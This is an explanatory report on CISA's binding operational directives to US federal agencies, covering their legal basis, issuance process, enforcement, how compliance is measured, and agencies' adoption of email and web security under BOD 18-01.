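# CISA binding operational directives and how fast federal agencies comply

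## What binding operational directives are and how they are issued

A binding operational directive (BOD) is a compulsory security order to the civilian agencies of the US federal government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), drafts these orders and follows up on them. Typically, CISA names a weakness in agencies' computer systems, tells agencies what to do about it and sets a deadline. The first directive, in May 2015, gave agencies 30 days to fix the most serious flaws in internet-facing systems. The newest patching directive, BOD 26-04 of June 2026, shortens some deadlines to three days, starting on 7 December 2026.

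Few other settings make it possible to measure how fast such orders change real systems. DHS has been sending dated orders to roughly a hundred agencies for eleven years, and after some of those orders it has scanned the agencies' systems from outside to see what changed. This speed also matters in planning for an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, because defenders might then have to harden many systems quickly. CISA already cites a milder version of this concern in *BOD 26-04* (2026), where it justifies the new rules partly on the grounds that attackers who use AI may leave agencies less time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

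A few terms come up in nearly every directive. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended. Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, let strangers read user names and passwords from servers that ran a common encryption library. An exploit is a technique or piece of code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the code, usually from the vendor, that removes the flaw. Agencies can remediate a vulnerability, or get rid of it, by patching it, changing a setting, or replacing or disconnecting the machine.

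Publicly known vulnerabilities carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier so that vendors, scanners and agencies can refer to the same flaw. Most also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current version, scores of 9 and above are critical, and scores from 7 to 8.9 are high. The base score reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage could follow, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. CISA's *BOD 22-01* says that under 4 percent of CVEs are known to have been exploited, and that attackers often chain several lower-scoring flaws together. Over time, the directives have moved away from severity and toward exploitation as the test of what agencies must fix first.

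### The law behind the orders

Congress authorized binding operational directives in the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA 2014), now part of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. Section 3552 defines a binding operational directive as a compulsory direction to an agency, meant to protect federal information and systems from "a known or reasonably suspected information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". Because reasonable suspicion is enough, DHS can issue a directive before an attack occurs or a specific flaw is found, and directives can cover subjects as different as email settings and a brand of antivirus software.

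Section 3553 gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue binding operational directives. The Secretary must consult the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, and the director may revise or repeal a directive that departs from OMB's policies. The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, about any directive that implements those standards, and to ensure that no directive conflicts with them. Section 3554 makes the head of each agency responsible for complying with the directives. CISA, which Congress set up in its present form in November 2018, handles the directives for the Secretary. A DHS directorate did so before then, so older documents refer to DHS where newer ones refer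 to CISA.

In December 2015 Congress created a second, faster instrument, the emergency directive (ED). If the Secretary identifies a "substantial threat" to an agency's information security, the Secretary may order the agency to take any lawful action in operating its systems. The Secretary must state the reasons for the directive and its duration, use the least intrusive means available, and report to Congress each year on the use of this power. These requirements do not apply to ordinary binding directives.

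The 2015 amendment also lets the Secretary use DHS's own intrusion detection and prevention tools against an imminent threat if the Secretary finds that a directive is not reasonably likely to bring a timely response. The Secretary must first notify OMB and the affected agency, and cannot delegate the decision. A January 2021 amendment lets DHS hunt for threats and vulnerabilities inside federal systems with or without the agency's permission.

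### Who must comply

The directives bind the federal civilian executive branch. They do not apply to "national security systems" or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page states. The exemption applies to systems more than to whole departments. A national security system is one that serves intelligence work, national security cryptology, or military command or weapons, is critical to a military or intelligence mission, or operates under the rules for classified information. An ordinary payroll or personnel system is not exempt just because it is important to such a mission. Defense and intelligence systems outside that definition are exempt if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on the mission.

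One department can therefore hold both kinds. The State Department, for example, must comply with directives, but its Bureau of Intelligence and Research belongs to the intelligence community. The example comes from *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit is still the most detailed public account of how the directives work.

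GAO found that CISA tracked compliance at 99 agencies, from the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs down to the Marine Mammal Commission and the Commission of Fine Arts. CISA did not track every civilian agency, and the Executive Office of the President was among those that had to comply but were not tracked. CISA officials told GAO that the list would change in fiscal year 2020, so 99 is only a rough guide to the current number. CISA now links to the current list from its directives page.

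Directives do not bind private companies, because the statute defines a directive as a direction to an agency, but they affect companies through their contracts. BOD 22-01 covers systems that a third party hosts for an agency, and CISA's guidance makes each agency responsible for keeping an inventory of those systems and pressing the providers for status updates. A commercial provider reports to its customer agency, which then reports to CISA. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the same arrangement for the newest directive, BOD 26-04, which does not apply to contractors but requires agencies to review their contracts with those who support or run their systems.

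The directives affect cloud companies more directly. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services for government use, responded to BOD 26-04 within a week. Its notice, FedRAMP (2026), makes the program's new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026 to match the directive. Other organizations don't have to follow the directives, but CISA would like them to. In coverage of BOD 26-04 by AFCEA, a professional association for government communications and technology, a CISA official said the agency posts directives publicly so that others can adopt them as best practice.

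Since December 2019, the U.S. Code has included a provision that DHS need not notify private entities before issuing a binding directive, a step that might slow it down. Two years earlier, DHS had ordered agencies to remove the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky.

### The directives from 2015 to 2026

DHS and CISA issued fifteen binding operational directives (BODs) between May 2015 and June 2026. The first two digits of each directive's number give the fiscal year, except in BOD 16-03. Emergency directives are numbered in the same sequence, which explains most of the gaps in BOD numbering.

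| Directive | Issued | What it asked of agencies |
|---|---|---|
| BOD 15-01 | 21 May 2015 | Fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems within 30 days. BOD 19-02 replaced it. |
| BOD 16-01 | 9 June 2016 | Let DHS assess their most vital systems ("high value assets"). BOD 18-02 replaced it. |
| BOD 16-02 | 27 September 2016 | Secure firewalls and other network devices against particular hacking tools. DHS closed it in March 2019. |
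| BOD 16-03 | 17 October 2016 | Report security incidents and annual security metrics in a set form. |
| BOD 17-01 | 13 September 2017 | Find and remove Kaspersky products. DHS closed it in July 2018. |
| BOD 18-01 | 16 October 2017 | Authenticate email and encrypt web traffic. |
| BOD 18-02 | 7 May 2018 | List high value assets, submit to assessments and fix major weaknesses. |
| BOD 19-02 | 29 April 2019 | Fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems in 15 days and high ones in 30. BOD 26-04 revoked it. |
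| BOD 20-01 | September 2020 | Publish a policy that lets outside researchers report vulnerabilities. |
| BOD 22-01 | 3 November 2021 | Fix vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog of known exploited ones by the dates listed there. BOD 26-04 revoked it. |
| BOD 23-01 | October 2022 | Keep finding all devices on their networks and scanning them for vulnerabilities (asset visibility). |
| BOD 23-02 | June 2023 | Take the management interfaces of network devices off the open internet, or put access controls in front of them. |
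| BOD 25-01 | December 2024 | Apply CISA's secure settings to cloud services. |
| BOD 26-02 | February 2026 | Find and replace edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, that their makers no longer support. |
| BOD 26-04 | 10 June 2026 | Patch according to risk, with the shortest deadlines for the most dangerous cases. |

The two 2026 directives address problems that DHS had already covered in earlier orders. BOD 26-02, which the government contracting news site ExecutiveGov reported on in *CISA Directive Seeks to Address Security Risks From Unsupported Edge Devices*, applies to the same kind of equipment as BOD 16-02 did ten years earlier. CISA (2026) presented BOD 26-04 as "harmonizing and improving" the two earlier patching directives, and ExecutiveGov reported that the new order supersedes and revokes them.

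### From a topic to a finished order

The DHS document GAO used in its audit divides the directive process into five steps: choosing a topic, drafting and approving the directive, distributing it, implementing it and reporting, and closing it out. CISA officials said DHS was supposed to follow this process from June 2016 on. DHS wrote it down in October 2017, and the document was still a draft in January 2020, by which time DHS had issued its first eight directives.

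A directive can start with a finding from a technical assessment, an administration priority, or a conversation with OMB or a company. When GAO did its audit, CISA's Federal Network Resilience division ran the process. A discussion group keeps a list of proposed topics and decides which to pursue. One member then writes a business case on the risk, the likely attackers and the possible fixes. At this stage, the division is also supposed to consider whether a directive is the right tool and ask agencies' chief information officers and security chiefs for their views on the idea.

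Staff then draft the order and a template for agencies' action plans. They may also hold a "table top", a dry run in which one or more agencies test the scope and requirements. OMB, NIST and DHS's lawyers review the package before the CISA director signs it.

Binding operational directives differ in when their deadlines start to run. In BOD 16-02, DHS counted 45 days from the date of the directive. In BOD 15-01, it counted 30 days from the weekly report that told an agency about its vulnerabilities, while in BOD 19-02 it counted from the scan's first detection. If a scan finds a flaw on a Monday and the report reaches the agency the following Sunday, the BOD 15-01 rule gives the agency six more days than a rule with the same number of days that counts from detection. BOD 18-02 counted from an agency's receipt of an assessment report, and under BOD 22-01 the deadline depends on the date CISA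 lists for each vulnerability in its public catalog. None of these deadlines is counted from when an attacker first learns of the flaw, so an agency that meets every deadline may still have been exposed for much longer than the deadline implies.

The drafters also decide whether an agency must fix the problem by the deadline or may file a plan instead. BOD 16-02 accepted either full mitigation within 45 days or a detailed plan with monthly updates until the work was done. Under BOD 18-02, a plan could extend the work to a year with the signature of a senior official responsible for risk. BOD 19-02 made filing a plan more burdensome. CISA sent the agency a partly filled form listing everything overdue, and the agency had three working days to add its constraints, interim measures and expected completion date.

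CISA was stricter in BOD 22-01. It ruled out waivers and told agencies to remove from the network any system they could not update in time, though it counted isolation as removal and invited agencies to discuss hard cases. The difference matters when reading compliance figures, because where a directive allows approved plans, an agency can be compliant while the vulnerable machine is still running.

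A directive can impose a one-time task, such as removing Kaspersky software, or a standing duty, such as patching under BOD 15-01, 19-02 and 22-01, which applied to each new vulnerability. This choice may affect speed more than any other. Once a standing directive is in force, CISA can set a new deadline for every agency by adding an entry to a catalog, without having to choose a topic, draft, consult or collect a signature again. CISA said it adds an entry within 24 hours of getting evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Standing directives have also taken over much of the work of emergency directives. CISA retired ten emergency directives issued from 2019 to 2024 at the same time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*, it did so because agencies had finished the required actions or BOD 22-01 now covered them.

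Staff notify every agency by email and telephone within 24 hours of a directive's signing. They may also post the text online and, in some cases, send each agency a baseline evaluation of where it stands. During implementation, a CISA team with a technical lead, a validation group and a data analyst tracks the agencies' plans, issues scorecards and writes a monthly status report. DHS closes a directive when every agency has met the requirements, when the order is no longer necessary (as when Congress put the Kaspersky ban into law), or when DHS wants to amend it. The process document calls the last part of this step "setting a higher bar". For example, DHS shortened the deadline for fixing critical flaws from 30 days in 2015 to 15 days in 2019.

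### Consultation and the time it takes

GAO's main complaint about the process was about the drafting stage. NIST officials said that DHS often came to them only one to two weeks before it planned to issue a directive, and did not always incorporate their technical comments. Officials at the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, said that CISA had not coordinated with them on vendor issues before the email and web directive. CISA did not dispute these accounts. Its officials acknowledged that their approach had been ad hoc in the past, but said that they sometimes have to issue a directive faster when the risk is high. They cited BOD 16-02, on network devices, which responded to a specific hacking threat.

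That defense is fair for BOD 16-02 but weaker for the email and web directive, which gave agencies between 90 days and a year to comply. With that much time, a few more weeks of talks with the purchasing office would have done little harm. GAO recommended that DHS specify when it consults other bodies. DHS agreed and had already begun regular meetings with NIST.

The network-device case also gives a rough idea of how fast the process can run when a threat is urgent. DHS published its technical report on the threat on 30 August 2016 and issued the directive four weeks later, on 27 September. According to GAO, agencies had until 14 November, about eleven weeks after the report, to fix their devices or file a plan. Staff may have begun drafting before the report came out, so four weeks is not a firm measure of drafting time. Still, the time before an urgent directive is issued can be a substantial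 part of the total, and compliance statistics leave it out because they are measured from a later date.

### What happens when an agency is late

CISA first relies on embarrassment within the government to get agencies to comply. Scorecards go to agency leaders, and a monthly status report shows which agencies have complied. The division's officials then decide whether to escalate to a late agency's senior officials. For several directives, DHS announced in advance that it would escalate to the deputy secretary or, for high value assets, to the head of the agency.

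DHS told GAO that it had made 22 escalations to the level of chief information officer or higher since BOD 15-01, which is not many for 99 agencies over more than four years. Perhaps most agencies complied after a phone call. But GAO also found that some agencies had missed the timelines in four of the five directives it examined closely, so much of the lateness evidently appeared in the monthly report and was not escalated. Some of it would not have required escalation, since an agency with a remediation plan on file had done what the order allowed.

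CISA staff met with OMB monthly to review the status reports and talked less formally each week. BOD 22-01 added a yearly report to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director. Only OMB can put financial pressure on agencies. Under Title 40 of the U.S. Code, its director may use the budget process to hold an agency head accountable, for instance by recommending a cut to the agency's information technology funds. DHS is also supposed to report to Congress, but has been slow to do so. By September 2019 it had delivered its implementation reports for fiscal years 2016 and 2017, and the 2018 report was still under review at OMB.

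The FISMA provisions on directives do not provide for fines. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that under BOD 22-01 agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline. OMB's power to recommend budget cuts is an awkward substitute, because an agency may be late for lack of money to replace old equipment, and a cut would delay it further. The same clause also allows OMB to recommend an increase.

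## How compliance is measured

CISA bases its scorecards and status reports on its own scans, monitoring tools inside agencies' networks, and agencies' own reports. Inspectors general and private firms also publish figures. These sources can give different results for the same agency in the same month, and data from a single source can yield several compliance rates.

### Scanning from outside

CISA regularly scans agencies' internet-accessible systems, which it calls Cyber Hygiene scanning. GAO found in a 2020 audit that CISA was using a commercial scanner to look for vulnerabilities and its own software to check web and email settings. CISA sent each agency a weekly report listing the flaws it found, the affected systems and advice on fixing them. In June 2019, it added daily notices of newly detected critical and high-severity flaws.

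These scans produce the most trustworthy compliance figures, because CISA collects the data itself and scans every agency the same way. If an agency claims to have patched a web server and the flaw is still there, the next scan will usually show it. But the scans can't reach devices inside an agency's network, and they can miss internet-facing systems that a contractor runs for the agency.

In 2018, the inspector general of the National Archives (NARA) wrote to the head of the agency that DHS's scans of 9 June put it at 94 percent on the web requirements of the email and web security directive and 73 percent on the email requirements (Springs, 2018, *NARA's Compliance with Binding Operational Directive 18-01*). Those percentages left out the websites that third parties ran for the Archives, several of which collected personal or proprietary information, and the vendors that sent email on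 its behalf. The Archives' security staff knew of two such vendors, but the inspector general's office found others, including the company that emails staff when the Archives activates its emergency plan.

The Archives also had to send DHS a monthly status report, which could have filled the gap, but it sent back the results of DHS's own scans. The reports therefore couldn't be used to check the scans.

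Private firms can also run some of these checks. For example, an agency's DMARC setting, which specifies how receiving mail servers should handle mail that fails the domain's authentication checks, is in a public record. Email security companies have published their own counts of DMARC adoption, which can differ from the government's simply because they use different lists of domains. Some of these companies sell DMARC services, which gives them a reason to publicize low adoption.

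### Monitoring from inside

DHS set up the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program in 2012 to help agencies monitor their own networks. GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) describes how the program collects and reports data. Tools on an agency's network record its devices and software and send the information to a collection point, which compares it with expected values, such as the federal benchmark for a device's settings. The results go to the agency's dashboard. CISA's federal dashboard queries the agency dashboards so that CISA and OMB can see results from the whole civilian government. GAO had earlier put the program's estimated cost at around $10 billion through 2031.

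Installing the tools did not immediately give CISA the detail it needed. In May 2022, a CISA official told a House panel that all federal civilian agencies had updated their agreements to share object-level data, which covers individual items rather than agency totals, according to FCW's *Agencies are sharing cyber data with CISA, officials say* (2022). BOD 22-01 also required agencies to report on known exploited vulnerabilities through CDM, and CISA aimed to have 50 percent of agencies doing so by September 2023. By June the share was 55 percent, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Beating Targets for Agency Automated CDM Reporting* (2023). That beat the target, but 45 percent of agencies had still not met the requirement a year and a half after the directive came out.

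The dashboards' automated data are also not always reliable. *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2021) shows that in 2020 the government was still tracking the percentage of agencies whose device data were good enough to calculate a reliable risk score. GAO surveyed the 23 largest civilian agencies for its 2025 audit, and 20 reported problems with data integration or quality. Sixteen had trouble with their hardware inventories, including devices that appeared more than once. Seven said they had to correct data by hand before using them in annual security reports, and three of those had to do so every time.

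Duplicate device records can distort compliance figures. If an unpatched server appears twice, the agency seems to have two vulnerable machines, and if a patched one appears twice, the agency's compliance rate rises even though no more devices have been patched. CISA depends on agencies' cooperation to fix the records because it has neither the capability nor the authority to operate inside their networks.

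### Self-reported and validated compliance

FISMA requires the head of each agency to report on how adequate and effective the agency's security is, according to CISA's *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024). Much of this reporting consists of counts that the agency makes itself. Under CISA's *FY24 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2023), for example, each agency counts the systems it runs at each level of importance, the systems contractors run for it, and the high value assets it has reported under BOD 18-02.

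Agencies also report on particular directives. In a 2020 audit, GAO examined how often DHS checked these reports for five directives. DHS had used scans to validate agencies' compliance with two of them, one on patching internet-facing systems and one on email and web security. For the other three, on network devices, Kaspersky software and high value assets, it relied on what agencies told it.

CISA officials told GAO that many of the devices were inside agencies' networks, where CISA's scans could not detect them, and that some of the weaknesses were in security procedures that no scan could assess. They said CISA had no automated way to look inside the networks and too few staff to check by hand. They added that agencies were responsible for managing and verifying their own remediation plans.

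GAO accepted that CISA could not check everything, but thought it could check a selection, starting where the risk was greatest. This seems right to me, because even a few spot checks would have given some idea of how often self-reports were wrong. The network-device directive suggests that this was worth knowing. DHS reported that agencies had completed all the required actions by October 2018, but when GAO asked 12 agencies for evidence, two could not show that they had finished.

 

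A gap between an agency's reports and outside scan results can come from poor records as easily as from unpatched devices, and an agency often has better information about its own systems than an outside scan provides. But unless someone checks, a mistaken report that the work is done looks the same as an accurate one. During one emergency directive, some agencies reported devices as patched when they were not.

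GAO recommended that DHS develop a strategy for independently validating selected self-reports, and DHS agreed. In April 2021, CISA added a risk-based approach to validation to its written process for directives, so GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. Staff are now supposed to decide early in drafting a directive which data they will use to track and validate compliance. GAO's closing note describes the new procedure but does not include the number of checks CISA has made under it, so readers cannot tell from the note how reliable any particular self-reported figure since 2021 is.

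### BOD 23-01 and the view inside networks

An agency has to know which devices it has before it can say what share of them it has patched. CISA addressed this in October 2022 with *Binding Operational Directive 23-01*. In announcing the directive, CISA cited a gap in its view of federal networks that the SolarWinds intrusions, discovered in late 2020, had made clear. The directive gave agencies until 3 April 2023 to meet the following schedule.

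| What agencies had to do | How often or how fast |
|---|---|
| Search their networks for devices (asset discovery) | Every 7 days |
| Start scanning those devices for vulnerabilities | Every 14 days |
| Update the scanner's list of known flaws | Within 24 hours of the vendor's update |
| Start sending results to the CDM dashboard | Within 72 hours |
| Start a special scan when CISA asks for one | Within 72 hours, with available results in 7 days |

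The directive told agencies to "initiate" scans every 14 days because large agencies may not be able to finish a scan in that time. CISA (2022) explained that an agency should start the next scan on schedule anyway and submit the results of the unfinished one. A dashboard can therefore be up to date on some of an agency's machines and weeks behind on others. The directive excluded short-lived systems such as containers, software that a third party manages as a cloud service, and networks with no physical connection to anything else. CISA warned that agencies often wrongly put networks in this last group.

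Even an agency that kept to the schedule could be slow to notice a new flaw. If the scanner was updated to detect the flaw just after a scan had begun, the next scan might be 14 days away, and the results could take another 3 days to start reaching the dashboard. That adds up to about 17 days, while BOD 26-04 allows only three in the most dangerous cases. Agencies can also learn of flaws in other ways, such as from vendors' notices.

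Public evidence on the directive's results is mostly indirect. CISA must report on it every year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director, and every quarter to OMB. The federal performance goal for 2023 set a numeric target for automated reporting but only required "measurable progress" on discovering devices and their flaws, according to MeriTalk. In GAO's 2025 survey, two years after the April 2023 deadline, 22 of the 23 agencies said that CDM had helped reduce their exposure, but 16 still had trouble with their hardware inventories. Neither figure measures how many agencies search their networks every 7 days or scan them every 14 days.

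### What to count, and from when

Compliance rates can vary widely even with good data, depending on whether the unit measured is a flaw, a device, a domain or a whole agency.

Measured compliance with BOD 18-01, the email and web directive, depends heavily on whether domains or agencies are counted. Using DHS scans from May 2019, GAO calculated that agencies were 83 to 99 percent complete on each requirement across all their domains. Only 6 of 83 agencies (7 percent) had met every requirement on every domain. The domain count is the better guide to how much had changed, but it doesn't show how many agencies had finished.

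Counting the agencies that fully comply especially disadvantages large agencies. In GAO's sample, one agency had 2 email domains and another had 262. If each domain independently had a 99 percent chance of being set up correctly, the small agency would have a 98 percent chance of full compliance and the large one about 7 percent, even though both were equally careful. Real errors tend to cluster because one mistake in a shared system can affect many domains, so the true gap is probably smaller.

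The total used to calculate a compliance percentage can also change. GAO counted 83 of the 99 agencies that CISA tracked, leaving out those with missing data or no detectable email domains. Agencies also keep adding websites and servers, and each new one has to meet the requirements. Between October 2018 and May 2019, three more agencies reached full compliance and three fell out of it, so the number of fully compliant agencies stayed at six.

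DHS's figures on high value assets changed even more when it changed which weaknesses it counted. DHS wanted agencies to fix 45 percent of the serious weaknesses in these systems within 30 days, but it reported that they fixed only about 30 percent. Some weaknesses could not be fixed that quickly because they required a redesign of the network. In July 2020 DHS separated these structural weaknesses from configuration mistakes, and set a target of fixing 75 percent of the configuration mistakes within 30 days. GAO approved, and the split is sensible, but an agency could get much closer to the new target than to the old one without fixing anything faster.

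The figures also cover only the assets that DHS had assessed, so they omit weaknesses in the rest. DHS completed 134 assessments in fiscal years 2018 and 2019, but its own rules called for 284.

GAO drew its sample of 12 agencies at random from those that had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2017, so the results may not hold for small commissions with a handful of technical staff. Three of the 12 (25 percent) fully complied with BOD 18-01 in May 2019, compared with 7 percent of the larger group.

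BOD 15-01 gave agencies 30 days from the weekly report to fix a flaw, but the patching times that GAO published start at first detection. An agency that learned of a flaw from the report 5 days after DHS detected it, and fixed it 28 days later, met its deadline but counts as late in the published figures, at 33 days. The difference matters little for a flaw that stays open for months, but it can change whether a flaw fixed near the deadline counts as on time.

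### Ten flaws at one agency

The way someone summarizes repair times can greatly change how fast an agency appears to comply. In an invented example, a scan finds ten critical flaws at one agency on the same day, and the agency has 30 days to fix each of them. The fixes take 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 105 and 250 days.

The agency's median time to fix a flaw is 6 days, which looks excellent, but its mean is 40 days, well past the deadline. It fixed 80 percent of its flaws on time, so it fails under a rule that requires agencies to fix every flaw on time.

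GAO preferred the median for its four-year table of patching times because a few extreme values pulled the average up. The median is a good measure of how fast an agency usually patches but a poor measure of how exposed it is, since an attacker needs only one way in, and two of the flaws stayed open for months.

The example also gets stranger if someone does the calculation before the agency has finished. A flaw has no closing time until it closes, so an average of closing times leaves out every flaw that is still open. Here is how the same agency would look on three different dates:

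| Days since detection | Flaws closed | Mean time to close | Median time to close | Share of closed flaws fixed on time | Share of all ten fixed on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 5.6 days | 4.5 days | 100% | 80% |
| 110 | 9 | 16.7 days | 5 days | 89% | 80% |
| 250 | 10 | 40 days | 6 days | 80% | 80% |

On day 60, the agency has a mean fix time of under 6 days and has met the deadline for every flaw it has closed, but two critical flaws are a month overdue. Its mean then rises each time it fixes an old flaw. If it never fixed the last one, its mean would stay at 16.7 days. An agency that clears its backlog can therefore look slower than one that ignores it.

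Only the last column stays the same, because its denominator includes all ten flaws. That method works once all ten deadlines have passed. Until then, the count should leave out flaws that agencies still have time to fix, because they are not yet successes or failures.

An average can also include flaws that are still open. The simplest way is to count each one at its age so far, which gives a minimum. On day 60, the mean would be at least 16.5 days instead of 5.6. Statisticians use a more careful method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, developed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. It estimates the share of flaws still open after any given number of days, using each open flaw for as long as it was observed. Both methods require the detection dates of the open flaws, which published summaries, including GAO's four-year table, generally leave out.

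## Securing email and websites under BOD 18-01

On 16 October 2017, DHS ordered civilian agencies to make their email harder to forge and to encrypt traffic to their websites. Few directives have left as good a public record of how fast agencies acted, because much of the work was changing settings that outsiders can see. Three email security companies checked those settings repeatedly during the year agencies had to comply.

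### How forged email works

The basic email system does not check who sent a message. Every message has two sender addresses. The sending server gives an "envelope" address when it connects to the receiving server, but readers rarely see it. They see the "From" line in their inbox instead. A forger can put anything in either place, so a server anywhere in the world can send a message that seems to come from the Social Security Administration. The company Agari protected about 400 government domains in 2017 and counted 85.6 million fraudulent emails between April and October of that year, according to International Business Times' *DMARC*.

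DHS's *BOD 18-01* required agencies to use a set of standards that work together, which are described in its guidance. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. The owner publishes the list in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in a message's envelope address and checks whether the sending server is on it.

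DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) uses a cryptographic signature instead. The sending server signs each message, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner publishes. If the signed parts of the message change in transit, the check fails.

Neither SPF nor DKIM alone protects the "From" address that readers see. A forger can pass SPF by putting his own domain, with a valid SPF list, in the envelope and an agency's address in the "From" line. The two standards also give the real domain's owner no widely used way to ask receivers to block messages that fail.

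DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) fills both gaps. A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line, a condition called alignment. By default, a subdomain counts as a match. The domain's owner publishes a policy for messages that fail. Receivers deliver them as usual under "none", put them in the junk folder under "quarantine", and refuse them under "reject". The owner can also ask receivers for reports on mail they have seen from the domain.

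DMARC protects only a domain and its subdomains, so a forger can still send mail from a similar-looking domain. It also depends on receiving mail systems to check messages. In July 2018, Agari's *Executive branch DMARC adoption hits 81%* (2018) reported that more than 79 percent of the world's inboxes supported DMARC. DHS strongly recommended that agencies check their own incoming mail but did not require it, so an agency could fully comply and still accept forged mail from other people's domains.

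### Encrypting mail and web traffic

BOD 18-01 also addressed eavesdropping on email through STARTTLS, which a receiving mail server uses to signal that it can encrypt a message in transit. STARTTLS makes it harder to read messages by only listening to the connection, but it does not force the sender to encrypt, so an attacker who can tamper with the connection may be able to prevent encryption by removing the signal.

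The basic protection for websites is HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol. Anyone on the path between a visitor and an HTTP site can read the traffic, change it or impersonate the site. HTTPS prevents this, but a visitor's browser may still try HTTP first, and an attacker can intercept that request. With HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security), a site instructs browsers to use only HTTPS from then on and to stop users from clicking past warnings about a bad security certificate. A browser must receive this instruction once before it can follow it. Preloading closes that gap by building into browsers a list of domains that they will contact only over HTTPS.

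Preloading covers every subdomain at once, so an agency does not have to find and configure each one. However, any subdomain without HTTPS, including internal sites that only staff use, becomes unreachable in the major browsers.

DHS also told agencies to turn off SSLv2 and SSLv3, two encryption protocols from the 1990s, and RC4 and 3DES, two older ciphers (the algorithms that scramble the data). Researchers had shown that just leaving SSLv2 on could expose traffic that used a newer protocol. NIST had marked RC4 as not approved for federal systems in 2014, and in 2017 it urged 3DES users to move off it as soon as possible. DHS said the web requirements would address seven of the ten most common vulnerabilities it was finding on agencies' networks.

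### The deadlines

Agencies had 30 days to send DHS a plan. They had to report their progress after 60 days, then every 30 days until they finished.

| Deadline | Email | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2018 (90 days) | Offer STARTTLS on all internet-facing mail servers. Publish SPF and a DMARC policy of at least "none" for every second-level domain, with an address for reports. | |
| 13 February 2018 (120 days) | Turn off SSLv2, SSLv3, RC4 and 3DES on mail servers. | Use HTTPS and HSTS on all public sites. Turn off the same old protocols and ciphers. Give DHS a list of domains to preload. |
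| 16 October 2018 (one year) | Set DMARC to "reject" for every second-level domain and every host that sends mail. | |

A second-level domain is the name an agency registers, such as dhs.gov. Agencies had to apply the "reject" policy to all failing mail by the final deadline and could not keep a weaker policy on a subdomain.

### How a domain gets to "reject"

Changing a DMARC policy takes one edit to a DNS record. Finding out who legitimately sends mail in the agency's name is harder, because the senders can include a payroll provider, a newsletter service, an alert system and a dozen other contractors. Security staff may not know about all of them, as the inspector general at the National Archives found.

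DHS pointed agencies to NIST's advice to publish a DMARC policy of "none" first, even before setting up SPF or DKIM. Mail keeps flowing, and within about 48 hours the agency starts getting reports on which servers are sending mail as its domain and whether that mail passes. DHS recommended starting with the most important senders, such as the main mail server, payroll and invoicing, then checking which of the remaining failures came from senders the agency had authorized. The agency can fix a legitimate sender by adding it to the SPF list or having it sign with DKIM, and by making sure the domain matches the "From" line.

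Once legitimate mail passes, the agency can tighten the policy gradually. DMARC lets the domain owner apply a policy to only a percentage of failing mail, and DHS cited a 13-step schedule from Google. The schedule starts with monitoring, moves to quarantining 1 percent of failing messages, then 5 percent, and so on up to rejecting all of them.

An agency that skips these steps will block its own mail. Suppose a payroll company sends pay notices from its own servers with the agency's address in the "From" line. SPF passes for the payroll company's domain, but that domain doesn't match the agency's, so DMARC fails. Under "none" the staff still get their notices, but under "reject" the notices never arrive, even in the junk folder. Proofpoint's *Agency Plan of Action for DHS BOD 18-01*, a template from another of the three companies, warned that some outside senders authenticate their mail in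 a way that can't pass the alignment check, so an agency would have to find them early and arrange a change.

Forwarding and mailing lists cause similar trouble. If a server forwards a message without changing the envelope address, the message comes from a server that isn't on the SPF list. Older mailing list software often alters the subject line or adds a footer, which breaks the DKIM signature.

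None of this applies to a domain that sends no mail, so the agency can set its DMARC policy to "reject" and publish an SPF record that lists no servers. DHS still encouraged agencies to briefly use "none" first, in case the domain turned out to be sending mail.

### The adoption curve

The counts for the start and end of the period come from Agari's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), and the rest come from Agari's posts in January, July and October.

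| Date | Domains with any DMARC record | Domains at "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017, when DHS issued the order | 18% | under 10% |
| Early November 2017 | 33% | 12% |
| Mid-December 2017 | 47% | |
| Mid-January 2018, at the first deadline | 63% | 18% |
| Mid-July 2018 | 81% | 52% |
| September 2018 | | 64% |
| 15 October 2018, the day before the final deadline | 85% | 74% |

Agencies did little more than the next deadline required. In the first three months, the share of domains with a DMARC record rose by 45 percentage points, while the share at "reject" rose by perhaps 10. Agencies then had nine months to reach "reject". That share rose by about 34 points in the first six months and 22 in the last three, so the pace increased only somewhat as the deadline approached.

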